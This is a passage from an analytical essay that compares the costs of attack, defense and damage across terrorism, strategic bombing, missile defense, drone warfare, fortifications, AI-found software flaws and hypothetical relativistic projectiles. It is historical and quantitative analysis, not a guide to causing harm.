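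Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome the destruction.

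Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have one attacker and one defender, and both sides' investments grow together. Bostrom's thought experiment has a huge number of possible attackers, each of whom needs to spend almost nothing to make a bomb that can destroy a city. If one in ten million of the world's eight billion people would use the bomb, there would be 800 attackers. To keep the expected number of destroyed cities to 0.1, the authorities would have to stop all but one attempt in 8,000. If only one person in a billion would use it, there would be eight attackers, and the authorities could let one attempt in 80 through. The share of attempts they must stop therefore depends heavily on how many people want to destroy a city, and hardly at all on how rich those people are.

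The two arguments are compatible. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result requires that a defender can win at any point he fully covers, and nobody can defend a city against a bomb that has already gone off in its center. The defender would therefore have to cover the kitchens where people might build one. Bostrom considers this remedy in the form of surveillance and policing thorough enough to stop almost any individual before he acted. That would also be saturation, but it would greatly reduce privacy, and whoever ran the system might abuse it.

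The thought experiment shows what would follow if destruction became that easy, but it is not evidence that this will ever happen. Bostrom infers from history that humanity has avoided such a discovery by luck and has no way to undo one. A critic can answer that a long run of inventions without such a discovery is at least weak evidence that they are rare. A technologically mature civilization would have already made all the possible discoveries, so it would know whether dangerous ones are rare.

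His attackers also pose a different danger than an extortionist does. Schelling points out that coercion works only if the victim can avoid the pain by giving in. Paying one person with a kitchen bomb does not stop the next one, and some attackers may not want payment.

### Doubts about the concept

Glaser and Kaufmann wrote partly to answer critics who say the balance can't be measured. They argue that measuring it takes much the same work military analysts already do to estimate what forces an attack would require. Such estimates can still be badly wrong. In 1914 Europe's powers expected a short war, which scholars often attribute to their failure to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had helped defenders.

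The choice of unit creates another difficulty. Garfinkel and Dafoe list money, military capability and the well-being that people give up for it. Money is the easiest to count, but an army of conscripts looks cheap in a budget even though the conscripts may give up a great deal of well-being. The direction of the balance is often clearer than its size. In the missile example, a defender who isn't sure whether his interceptors work with probability 0.5 or 0.95 doesn't know whether he needs ten per missile or three. He still knows that he will have to outspend the attacker if interceptors and missiles have the same price and he has none of the remedies above.

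Critics also object that most weapons can be used for both offense and defense. Tanks can lead an invasion or drive one back. A shield that protects a country's cities from missiles also protects them from retaliation if that country strikes first. But Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio doesn't depend on classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, because it compares what each side has to spend in total.

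The objection does count against Jervis's hope that states can show peaceful intentions by choosing defensive forces. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes two schools that disagree about this. Defensive realists, who think states mostly seek security, hold that a state's choice of forces may reveal its intentions. Offensive realists, who think states seek as much power as they can get, call this hopeless because aggressors have reasons to hide their plans.

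Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the way armies fight matters more than the weapons they have. In what he calls the modern system, attackers move in small groups, use cover and suppress the defenders with supporting fire, while defenders hide, spread out in depth and hold troops in reserve. Two battles turned out differently than they should have if technology had decided them. In March 1918, when technology is usually thought to have strongly favored defenders, German troops broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with large advantages in tanks and aircraft, but they gained only a few miles and lost hundreds of tanks to a deep German defense.

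Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance assuming that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, and treat differences in skill separately. They keep the definition clear this way but concede much of Biddle's point, since one can't predict from the balance alone who will win an actual war. Many historians, for example, blame France's defeat in 1940 less on the missing fortifications than on the French command, which had sent its main mobile reserve toward the Netherlands, far from the German breakthrough.

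Biddle's examples are all battles for ground, in which thousands of soldiers have to cooperate under fire. Schelling's delinquent needs much less skill to burn down a house, and a missile crew needs only enough to launch at a stationary city. Skill may matter a great deal in missile defense, where a well-trained crew could raise the chance of an interception. But Biddle's evidence gives little reason to think that an unskilled attacker who only wants to destroy would fail as often as an unskilled invader.

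## What weapons and wars show about the costs

People who think destruction is cheap often point to the September 11, 2001, attacks, in which 19 hijackers killed 2,977 people. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, reported in 2004 that the plotters had spent between $400,000 and $500,000. In 2002 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the city's losses through June of that year at $33 billion to $36 billion, counting property, cleanup and lost earnings, including what the dead would have earned. The lower loss estimate is 66,000 times the higher estimate of the plot's cost.

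Broader estimates of the damage from the September 11 attacks are far larger. In 2011 the *New York Times* put the cost to the United States at $3.3 trillion, but about three quarters of that was for the wars that followed. The attacks did not force the United States to invade Iraq, and another attacker could not count on a victim to react the same way.

The plot could also have cost more, because the Commission left out the Afghan camps where the hijackers trained. The Commission cited a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda as a whole spent about $30 million a year. Even if we charge three full years of that budget to the plot, the damage to New York was still about 370 times the cost.

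All these ratios compare the attack cost, A, with damage, which is part of the loss, L, but leave out the cost of defense, D. In 2008 Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated that the reinforced cockpit doors airlines fitted after the attacks cost about $40 million a year. Doors like these would probably have kept the hijackers from the controls. One year of doors costs at least 80 times what the plot did, so attacking was cheaper than defending. But New York's losses equaled the cost of the doors for more than 800 years.

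The doors look like a bargain partly because we know which attack they would have stopped. Before 2001, airlines would have had to pick them from a long list of precautions, most of which would have stopped nothing. Mueller and Stewart estimated that American spending on domestic security rose by more than $1 trillion over the decade after the attacks. That money bought protection against many plots, most of which nobody attempted.

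### The attacks missing from the ratio

September 11 is famous because it succeeded, and no other terrorist attack has killed as many people. Using it to estimate what destruction usually costs makes the cost look too low, because the estimate leaves out the attacks that failed or did less damage.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than the September 11 hijackers, as well as trained chemists and its own factory. The weapons analyst Amy Smithson estimated that it spent about $30 million on its program to make the nerve gas sarin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, at about $2.3 million per death. The September 11 plotters spent less than $170 per death. The sect also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but apparently killed nobody with either.

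Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. An attacker who keeps trying will spend an average of c/p for each success. If c is $500,000 and one attempt in a thousand works, each success costs $500 million. New York's losses were still 66 times that. The attacker's spending would equal or exceed those losses only if no more than one attempt in 66,000 succeeded. Including failed attempts therefore greatly lowers the ratio of damage to cost but doesn't reverse it, at least for an attack that does this much damage.

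Most successful attacks do far less damage. Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment examined 40 jihadi cells that had plotted attacks in Europe between 1994 and 2013, including some that failed, and estimated that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Hardly any killed more than a handful of people. Plans dropped after a week leave no record, so no study can count them.

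Millions of people could raise $500,000, so if that were all it took to do $33 billion of damage, there would probably have been many more such attacks. Groups of people who are willing to die, competent enough to carry out the plan and able to avoid the police for a year or two seem to be scarce, and a price in dollars leaves most of that out.

### Bombing a country that shoots back

States have also suffered heavy losses when they tried to destroy things and the victim could fight back. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported in 1945 that the American and British air forces had lost about 158,000 airmen and 40,000 aircraft in the air war in Europe. It counted at least 305,000 German civilians killed and 3.6 million homes destroyed or badly damaged. The Allies lost about one airman for every two German civilians who died. That ratio overstates the losses from destroying cities,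 because the same air forces also attacked oil plants and railways and supported the armies. Even so, it is far higher than in the September 11 attacks, in which 19 hijackers killed 2,977 people.

Germany's own long-range weapons were poor value too. According to the historian Michael Neufeld, the V-2 rocket program cost roughly $500 million in wartime dollars, and the rockets killed about 5,000 people. That is about $100,000 per death, or about two-fifths of the $240,000 or so that a B-17 bomber cost.

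Germany also paid heavily to defend itself. Edward Westermann, who studied the German anti-aircraft forces, found that crews using the older 88-millimeter guns fired about 16,000 shells in 1944 for each aircraft they shot down. At about 80 reichsmarks a shell and the prewar exchange rate, those shells cost around $500,000, or twice the price of a B-17. The Allies also lost the bomber's ten trained crewmen, so it is hard to say which side lost more. Neither side had a cost advantage close to the one an arsonist has over the people who build a city.

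Japan's defenses were much weaker by 1945. On the night of March 9, 279 American B-29 bombers flew low over Tokyo, burned about 16 square miles of the city, and killed more than 80,000 people. The Americans lost 14 bombers, which had cost roughly $640,000 each, or about $9 million in total. That figure depended on both the bomber and the target's defenses. The B-29 was a better bomber than the B-17, but flying it low over Berlin in 1943 would have cost more.

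The $9 million also leaves out the cost of having a bomber force. The B-29 program cost about $3 billion, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. After that spending, additional destruction cost much less. The Survey calculated that it would have taken 220 B-29s with ordinary bombs to match what one bomber did to Hiroshima. But nuclear forces as a whole remained expensive. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study led by Stephen Schwartz, put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. About 7 percent of that went to building the bombs and warheads, and much of the rest paid for missiles, aircraft and submarines that could deliver them even after an enemy had struck first.

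### Nitze's rule

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defending the United States against nuclear missiles. Two years later his adviser Paul Nitze proposed that any defense it produced had to work, survive an attack on itself and be "cost effective at the margin." The third test meant that adding defense had to be cheap enough that the other side would gain nothing by adding missiles to overcome it. Otherwise, he warned, a defense would encourage the enemy to build more weapons. This test requires an exchange ratio above 1, meaning that an attacker must spend more than a dollar to cancel each added dollar of defense.

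An interceptor's price is much lower if money already spent is left out. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* reports that Pentagon analysts estimated in 2021 that 31 new ground-based interceptors would cost an average of $498 million each, including development. The 21 operational interceptors account for $2.3 billion of the total, or about $110 million each. Once development is paid for, $110 million is the better guide to the price of one more.

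Reagan's government adopted the cost test in a secret directive, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). One official argued in a memorandum, since published by the State Department, that the president's criteria had protected the program from the charge that it was destabilizing. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was never enthusiastic about the test. His undersecretary for policy, Ikle, complained in *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* that it required an advance guarantee against countermeasures that Americans had only imagined.

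Estimates of what those countermeasures would cost varied widely. A Soviet source claimed that an effective set would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the defense. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called this estimate extreme and argued that the cost ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose SDI. Neither side could show that it was right, because nobody had built the defense or the countermeasures.

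Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, argues that missile defense should not be rejected just because it fails the rule. The United States doesn't apply the rule to other weapons. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less, but the Navy still wants carriers. The rule also assumes that the enemy knows the true costs and both wants to spend enough to get through and can afford it. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, he writes, no sensible person would complain that they had cost more than the warheads.

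Costlow is right that D should be compared with L as well as with A. A single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the loss would be about $13 trillion before counting any buildings. A defense costing $1.2 trillion would be worth buying if it lowered the chance of losing one such city by about nine percentage points. Nitze's rule instead tests whether that protection would last once the enemy had time to respond. If a few more missiles restored the old danger, the $1.2 trillion would have bought very little.

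### The price of stopping ten missiles

The American Physical Society asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired together. It found that the country had spent about $400 billion on missile defense, in 2020 dollars, without producing a system shown to be effective against realistic attacks of this kind.

Its study explains in detail why interceptors in orbit are so expensive. They would try to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, which lasts less than five minutes. A satellite low enough to reach the missile in time can't stay above North Korea, because it has to keep circling the Earth. Nearly all the interceptors are therefore somewhere else when the missile takes off. The study estimated how many would have to be in orbit to ensure that enough were within reach:

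| Missiles launched together | Fuel | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors if people have 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | liquid | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | liquid | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 | liquid | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 | solid | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 | solid | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of satellites needed rises in proportion to the size of the salvo, so each additional missile requires hundreds more. Launching all the missiles at once helps the attacker because other interceptors would move into place after about 200 seconds. Switching to solid fuel, which burns faster, multiplies the defender's needs by at least four. These figures are generous to the defense because they assume that interceptors never fail and the enemy uses no countermeasures, and they leave the northern United States partly unprotected.

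The 5,500 interceptors needed against ten liquid-fuel missiles would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to deploy, or $10 billion to $18 billion per attacking missile. The study estimates that one more missile would cost the attacker about $20 million in 2021 dollars, based on the price of an American model. It concludes that the defender would have to spend 1,000 times as much as the attacker. Its figures give 500 to 900 times as much, but defense would fail Nitze's test even if the study had overestimated the cost of defense by a factor of ten.

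In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, a defense against every kind of missile attack that is now called Golden Dome. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars to develop, build and run for 20 years. According to the CBO details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, interceptors in space account for $743 billion of that total and could engage only ten missiles at once. Because each satellite lasts about five years, keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would mean building about 30,000. A large Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm the system.

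That is $74 billion for each missile in the salvo, or 3,700 times the missile's price. The ratio is higher than the physicists' largely because the CBO counted 20 years of replacements and planned for two shots at each target. If the physicists' constellation also had to be replaced every five years, it would cost $400 billion to $720 billion over the same period.

Cheap rockets do not seem to make much difference. The physicists used launch costs of $13 million to $22 million per ton and thought much cheaper launches and hardware might cut the total by a factor of ten or more. The CBO assumed launches would cost only $0.5 million per ton. At that price, launches make up less than 5 percent of the space layer's cost, but each satellite still costs $22 million on average because most of the money goes to hardware.

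Defense One (2026) reported that leaving out the space layer would lower the CBO's estimate to $448 billion. Ground-based interceptors also fail Nitze's test, but by far less than the satellites do. Each interceptor costs $110 million, about five and a half times as much as the $20 million missile it is meant to hit, so a defender who fires four at each missile spends 22 times as much as the attacker.

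The Pentagon rejects the CBO's total. Trump said in 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), and the current official figure is $185 billion over ten years. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, calls outside estimates false because they do not describe what he is building. In the same article, David Mosher of the CBO answers that the estimate prices the president's order, not the Pentagon's plan, which the program office has refused to discuss with him.

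They may both be right, because the plan is less ambitious than the order, and a government can spend much less if it doesn't try to stop a large attack. In September 2026 Guetlein said that Golden Dome was giving priority to stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He has also told Congress that he won't put the space interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

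A bad exchange ratio also matters less when the defender is much richer. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Suppose North Korea spent one percent of its yearly output, about $300 million, on 15 more missiles. At $18 billion per missile, the United States would need $270 billion to defend against them, or about 0.9 percent of its own output. It would have to spend much of that again every five years, but it could afford to. The same ratio would be ruinous against China, whose economy is much closer in size to America's.

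### Cheap drones and cheaper interceptors

The prices of attack drones and the weapons that stop them show how quickly an exchange ratio can change. In autumn 2022 Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, a slow, propeller-driven, Iranian-designed drone that flies to its target and explodes. The *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that a Shahed might cost as little as $20,000 to make. The missiles Ukraine was using against Shaheds cost from $140,000 for an old Soviet type to $500,000 for an American one.

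The imbalance was even greater in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that the US Navy was firing missiles costing about $2 million each at drones costing about $2,000 each.

By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making small interceptor drones that ram a Shahed or explode beside it, for about $2,500 each. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, put the price of a Shahed at about $35,000 that year. In March 2026 US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Merops interceptor drones that the Army was sending to the Middle East cost about $15,000 each.

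| Place and date | Attacking drone | Interceptor | Dollars for one interceptor per dollar for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, January 2023 | $20,000 | $140,000 to $500,000 | 7 to 25 |
| Red Sea, December 2023 | $2,000 | $2 million | 1,000 |
| Ukraine, 2025 | $35,000 | $2,500 | 0.07 |
| Middle East, March 2026 | $35,000 (CSIS price) | $15,000 | 0.43 |

In less than three years, the price of an interceptor in Ukraine fell by a factor of 56 to 200, which gave the defender the cost advantage. Even if only one interceptor in three hits, stopping a Shahed drone costs $7,500, about a fifth of the drone's price. The early missiles were expensive because engineers had designed them to catch fast aircraft that cost tens of millions of dollars. They had little reason yet to design an interceptor that could catch only slow drones.

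These ratios leave out the cost of radars, crews and interceptors stationed where no drones come. They also apply to only one point in a continuing contest. Russia has added faster, jet-powered drones and cheap decoys, and on one night in September 2025 it launched about 800 drones and decoys.

CSIS found that fewer than one Shahed drone in ten hit its target, so each hit cost Russia at least $350,000. That may still be worth paying to wreck a large transformer, but not to wreck a shed.

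In 1944, Germany attacked London with the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft packed with explosives. A British government study that November concluded that the campaign had cost the Allies nearly four times what it cost Germany. That figure combines the damage with the cost of defending, so it doesn't show which of the two made the ratio so high. The defense improved rapidly that summer. British commanders moved their guns to the coast in July, and the guns had new radar and shells that exploded near a target. In the first week after the move, the guns shot down about a sixth of the V-1s they engaged, and by the end of August about three quarters.

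### Flaws in software

AI is making it cheaper to find flaws in software, which helps whoever acts on them first. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in March 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found 22 security flaws in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. The model turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, which suggested that defenders would gain more. In April the company reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded 181 times in a similar test. By then, fewer than 1 percent of the possible flaws the new model had found in various programs had been fully fixed. These are a company's claims about its own products, and they measure what the models can do, not how many break-ins have happened. Still, they suggest that repairs are becoming the main cost of defense. Firefox has paid engineers who can quickly fix a flaw and send users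 the repair, whereas an old program maintained by one volunteer may stay open to attack for years. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win by finding most of the flaws, but this helps only if somebody also fixes them. Attackers also have costs besides finding flaws. *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (Hammes, 2021) cites former cyber operators who say that a sustained program of attacks is not cheap. It adds that the Stuxnet attack reportedly damaged about a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, yet Iranian production rose during the same period.

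### Walls and siege guns

The advantage had shifted between attackers and defenders many times before drones. Hammes writes that defense was dominant for much of the Middle Ages because taking a castle was slow and expensive. The land walls of Constantinople held off attackers for about a thousand years. In 1453 an Ottoman army with large cannon broke through them in less than eight weeks.

Italian engineers then developed low, thick earthen ramparts with angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along the foot of every wall. Cannonballs sank into the earth instead of shattering stone, and sieges again took months or years. These walls made attack expensive but were also very expensive to build. Siena spent so much on new fortifications in the 1550s that it had too little left for an army to relieve the city, and it lost its independence in 1555. The walls may have had a favorable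 exchange ratio, but Siena still ran out of money before its enemies did.

In 1914 the Belgian forts around Liège, built of concrete to withstand the guns of the 1880s, fell within two weeks, after the Germans brought up 420-millimeter howitzers. Later in the same war, hardly any attackers could cross the trenches. Hammes dates this period of strong defense from late in the American Civil War to near the end of the First World War. After that, he thinks, tanks and aircraft gave attackers back the advantage in conventional land battles.

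Hammes argues that the advantage depended on more than the weapons. A state needed taxes, foundries and trained gunners before it could use cannon to take castles quickly, so the advantage could shift decades after cannon were invented. Armies also had very different success with the same weapons. He notes that Azerbaijan beat Armenia in 2020 by attacking with modern drones and tactics, while Armenia defended itself with methods from the previous century.

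He predicted in 2021 that defense was becoming dominant again, because sensors and cheap drones would make it very dangerous for an army to move. The war in Ukraine has largely fitted his prediction. Since late 2022, both armies have usually suffered heavy losses for small gains of territory. But Russian missiles and drones have kept hitting power stations and apartment buildings hundreds of miles behind the front. Capturing places has become harder, but destroying them from a distance is still possible, and the history of sieges is mostly about capture.

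### Applying the record to mature technology

Nearly all of these reversals began when somebody invented a weapon or a defense that the other side had not prepared for. This cause of reversals would disappear at technological maturity, but we can't tell from the record which side would then have the advantage. An analyst looking only at Ukraine in January 2023 would have guessed that drones favored the attacker, and one looking in 2025 might have guessed the opposite.

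Technology could also change some of these costs. Aum Shinrikyo struggled with manufacturing that a more advanced society might find easy, and al-Qaeda had to find men willing to die. A threatener with reliable machines would need neither skilled chemists nor volunteers. The price of a satellite likewise reflects wages, small production runs and how the Pentagon buys things, all of which could change.

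The need for hundreds of interceptors in orbit to stop one missile is more likely to last. It arises because satellites keep moving and a missile burns for only a few minutes, so it would remain even if every satellite were free. But the number depends on how far an interceptor can travel in those minutes. The physicists assumed a top speed of four kilometers per second. If an interceptor could travel twice as far in the same time, it would cover about four times the area, and the defender would need roughly a quarter as many. A laser's beam arrives almost at once, but the physicists concluded that powerful enough lasers were at least 15 years away. A faster missile would leave any defense less time.

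## What relativistic projectiles and long-range beams could destroy, and at what cost

A relativistic projectile is an object sent at its target at a large fraction of the speed of light. It can come as close to that speed as its launcher's resources allow. It needs no explosive, because at 90 percent of the speed of light (0.9c) it carries more energy than an antimatter bomb of the same weight would release. To find the lowest attack cost, A, we assume that the target follows a predictable path and that nobody sees the attack coming or tries to stop it.

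The projectile's energy of motion is

K = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is its mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. At 0.9c, γ is 2.29, so one kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, equivalent to 28 megatons (million tons) of TNT. The school physics formula ½mv² would give less than a third of that. The energy climbs steeply near the speed of light. The same kilogram carries 0.44 megatons at 0.2c, 3.3 at 0.5c and 131 at 0.99c.

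An asteroid that hits the Earth typically travels at about 20 kilometers per second, according to Sagan and Ostro's *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). At that speed, it would take 580,000 tons of rock to match the kinetic energy of one kilogram at 0.9c.

### From wrecking a civilization to scattering a planet

Scattering the whole Earth takes 2.5 × 10³² joules. To deliver that much energy at 0.9c, a projectile would need a mass of at least 2.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, equal to a ball of rock about 11 kilometers across. That minimum assumes that all the energy goes into pulling the planet apart and none into heat.

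Wrecking a civilization takes far less energy. Sagan and Ostro put the threshold for a global catastrophe at 100,000 megatons, the energy of an asteroid about 1.5 kilometers wide. The impact would throw up enough pulverized rock to darken the sky and end agriculture, and would probably kill more than a billion people. A 3.6-ton projectile traveling at 0.9c would carry the same energy.

Life as a whole is much tougher than people. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) examines what would kill every tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive a few minutes at 150°C. In an ocean more than a few meters deep, the water would boil before radiation killed the tardigrades at the bottom, so the paper calculates the heat needed. Warming all 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of seawater by 100°C takes 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules.

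They call this a lower bound, because most of the heat would probably go into the upper ocean first. Some life might also survive in rock. In *Refugia from asteroid impacts on early Mars and the early Earth*, Sleep and Zahnle (1998) expect any survivors of a giant impact to be in deep water or well below the surface. On the other hand, evaporating water might trap more heat and cause further warming, which Sloan and colleagues think could lower the threshold by a factor of about 100.

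In *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an "extinction", which kills everything alive on a planet, from a "razing", which also makes it impossible for life to start again, for example by stripping away the air and oceans. For the Earth, their thresholds work out to 1.3 × 10²⁵ joules for an extinction and 1.3 × 10²⁸ joules for a razing. They also cite work on gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant stars. A burst that delivered only 1.3 × 10¹⁹ joules, about twice the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal, could destroy much of the ozone layer and perhaps cause a mass extinction.

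| Outcome for the Earth | Energy received (joules) | Mass with that energy at 0.9c | Time the Sun takes to emit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the ozone lost to gamma rays | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 110 kilograms | 0.03 microseconds |
| Global catastrophe from an asteroid | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 tons | 1 microsecond |
| Extinction (Barnes and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 110,000 tons | 0.03 seconds |
| Oceans 100°C warmer (Sloan and colleagues) | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 million tons | 1.5 seconds |
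| Razing (Barnes and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 110 million tons | 34 seconds |
| Planet scattered | 2.5 × 10³² | 2.1 trillion tons | 7.5 days |

The two estimates of the energy needed to kill all life differ by a factor of about 40, but both are less than 1/400,000 of the energy needed to scatter the planet.

The first two rows are less certain for a projectile, because the damage depends on how the energy arrives. A one-kilogram iron ball has about 30 kilograms of air in its path to the ground, so it would probably explode high in the atmosphere and raise little dust. Small amounts of energy can do so much harm because processes on the planet amplify the damage. According to *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026), the deadliest effects of a fairly close gamma-ray burst are the chain reactions that follow in the atmosphere and among living things.

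### Setting the energy against what is lost

Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. A one-kilogram projectile moving at 0.9c has as much kinetic energy as a city of ten million people uses in eight weeks, at the world's average rate per person. Rebuilding the city would surely take far more energy than that, so destroying it this way takes less energy than building it.

But a relativistic projectile is an expensive way to destroy a city. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy in that kilogram would cost about $3.2 billion. A hydrogen bomb is cheaper because its fuel already contains the energy, as wood does before a forest fire. A projectile carries only the energy its launcher gives it, so its advantages are speed and range.

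Vaporizing a swarm of solar collectors would take roughly as much energy as building it. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart to build one needs about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules to lift the material off the planet, and vaporizing all of that material would take perhaps 3 × 10³⁰ joules. An attacker could disable the collectors without vaporizing them, but a projectile that punched a small hole in a thin collector would keep most of its energy.

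The energy needed to lift the rock hardly matters to the owners, because a full swarm would collect that much in under 80 minutes. They would lose more from the delay. If they had to start again from nothing and wait 31 years, they would miss nearly 4 × 10³⁵ joules of sunlight, about 100,000 times the energy the attacker used. If some collectors still worked, they could rebuild sooner.

The energy that went into making the biosphere is a poor measure of its value. The Earth has absorbed about 1.5 × 10³⁴ joules of sunlight in four billion years, roughly 27 million times the energy needed to heat the oceans by 100°C. This ratio is as striking as Burke's but even less informative, because nobody paid for the sunlight, and losing the same plants and animals would be just as bad if they had evolved in half the time.

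We can still compare A with the loss, L, and with the building cost, B, if B means what it would take to restore life now. B then depends on what survives. After the Late Ordovician extinction, which may have followed a gamma-ray burst and killed 85 percent of marine species, biodiversity took about ten million years to recover, and the lost species did not return. People who had stored seeds, embryos and genetic records somewhere else might restock a planet much faster. To stop them, an attacker would have to find the stores or raze the planet. By Barnes and colleagues' thresholds, razing a planet takes 1,000 times as much energy as causing an extinction.

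### Getting a projectile up to speed

The energy a projectile carries is only the minimum an attacker must spend. A rocket would need far more, because it has to accelerate its own fuel. If its exhaust leaves at speed u, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass is

((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c))^(c/2u)

A rocket with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any existing engine's, would need a starting mass of 2.5 million kilograms to get one kilogram to 0.9c. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the post about a war between two galaxies, Beren therefore expects attackers to push projectiles from outside with lasers, magnetic sails or some kind of electric gun.

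Beren doesn't estimate how efficient this would be, but we can work out the limit for a laser pushing a perfect mirror. Energy and momentum must both balance, so the light that hits the mirror must carry

E = ½(γ − 1 + γv/c)mc²

Pushing a one-kilogram mirrored projectile to 0.9c with a laser takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of light, 77 percent of which ends up as the projectile's kinetic energy. At 0.2c the share is only 18 percent, because light reflected from a slower mirror keeps most of its energy. If the laser turns half its input power into light and half of that light misses the mirror, the attacker uses about five times the projectile's kinetic energy to bring it to 0.9c.

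The launcher also has to push the projectile over a great distance. Even at 1,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, the projectile would travel about 80 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun before reaching 0.9c. Building a laser that stays focused that far, or a track that long, might cost much more than the energy for one shot. But a civilization that already had the launcher could heat the Earth's oceans with only about seven seconds of the Sun's output, even if inefficiency multiplied the energy needed by five.

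### Gas, dust and magnetic fields

Gas and dust in interstellar space can damage anything moving through it at these speeds. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) calculates the damage for Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send gram-sized craft at 0.2c to Alpha Centauri, a little over four light-years away. Gas would weaken a quartz surface to a depth of about 0.1 mm. Dust would vaporize a layer about 0.5 mm thick, or up to about 1.5 mm if there is as much matter along the route as some measurements suggest.

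The recommended remedies are cheap: a needle shape, which meets fewer dust grains, and a graphite shield one to three millimeters thick. A grain wider than 0.015 millimeters would destroy the craft, but under the usual estimate of grain sizes, the chance of meeting one is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Radar and spacecraft have detected more large grains than that estimate allows, but even those measurements put the chance of meeting a grain wider than 0.01 millimeters below one in ten million.

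Their calculations stop at 0.5c. At 0.9c, each dust grain would hit with 63 times as much energy as at 0.2c. If erosion grew in proportion, a journey of 100 light-years would wear away about one or two meters of material. That would rule out small projectiles unless they were very long needles, but would make little difference to a rock 100 meters wide. This is only a rough extrapolation, and *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) states that there is no theory yet of how dust grains damage solids at such speeds. A craft might need a thick, heavy shield at the front, although the paper suggests that a fairly thin layer of ice might be enough if the craft kept replacing what wore away.

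Hitting the target may be harder for a projectile than surviving the trip. From Alpha Centauri, the Earth looks as small as a saucer on the Moon would look from the Earth. A projectile also picks up electric charge on the way, and magnetic fields between the stars then bend its path. Hoang and colleagues call this effect negligible, because even a craft with as much charge as it could hold without bursting would follow a curve with a radius of about 150 parsecs (490 light-years). But over the distance to Alpha Centauri, that curve would carry an unguided weapon off course by about 1,200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and one percent of the charge would still cause a miss by 12 times that distance. An attacker would have to get rid of the charge or steer the projectile, which would add sensors and fuel to an otherwise simple piece of metal.

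### Beams from whole stars

Light avoids most of these costs. A beam needs no projectile, and Beren estimates that 99.9 percent of its power would survive the journey between galaxies. But every beam spreads, so keeping it narrow is difficult. Light of wavelength λ from an emitter of width D makes a spot roughly λL/D wide at distance L (L here is a distance, not the victim's loss). Many small lasers can act as one wide emitter, called a phased array, if they are timed precisely enough for their waves to arrive in step.

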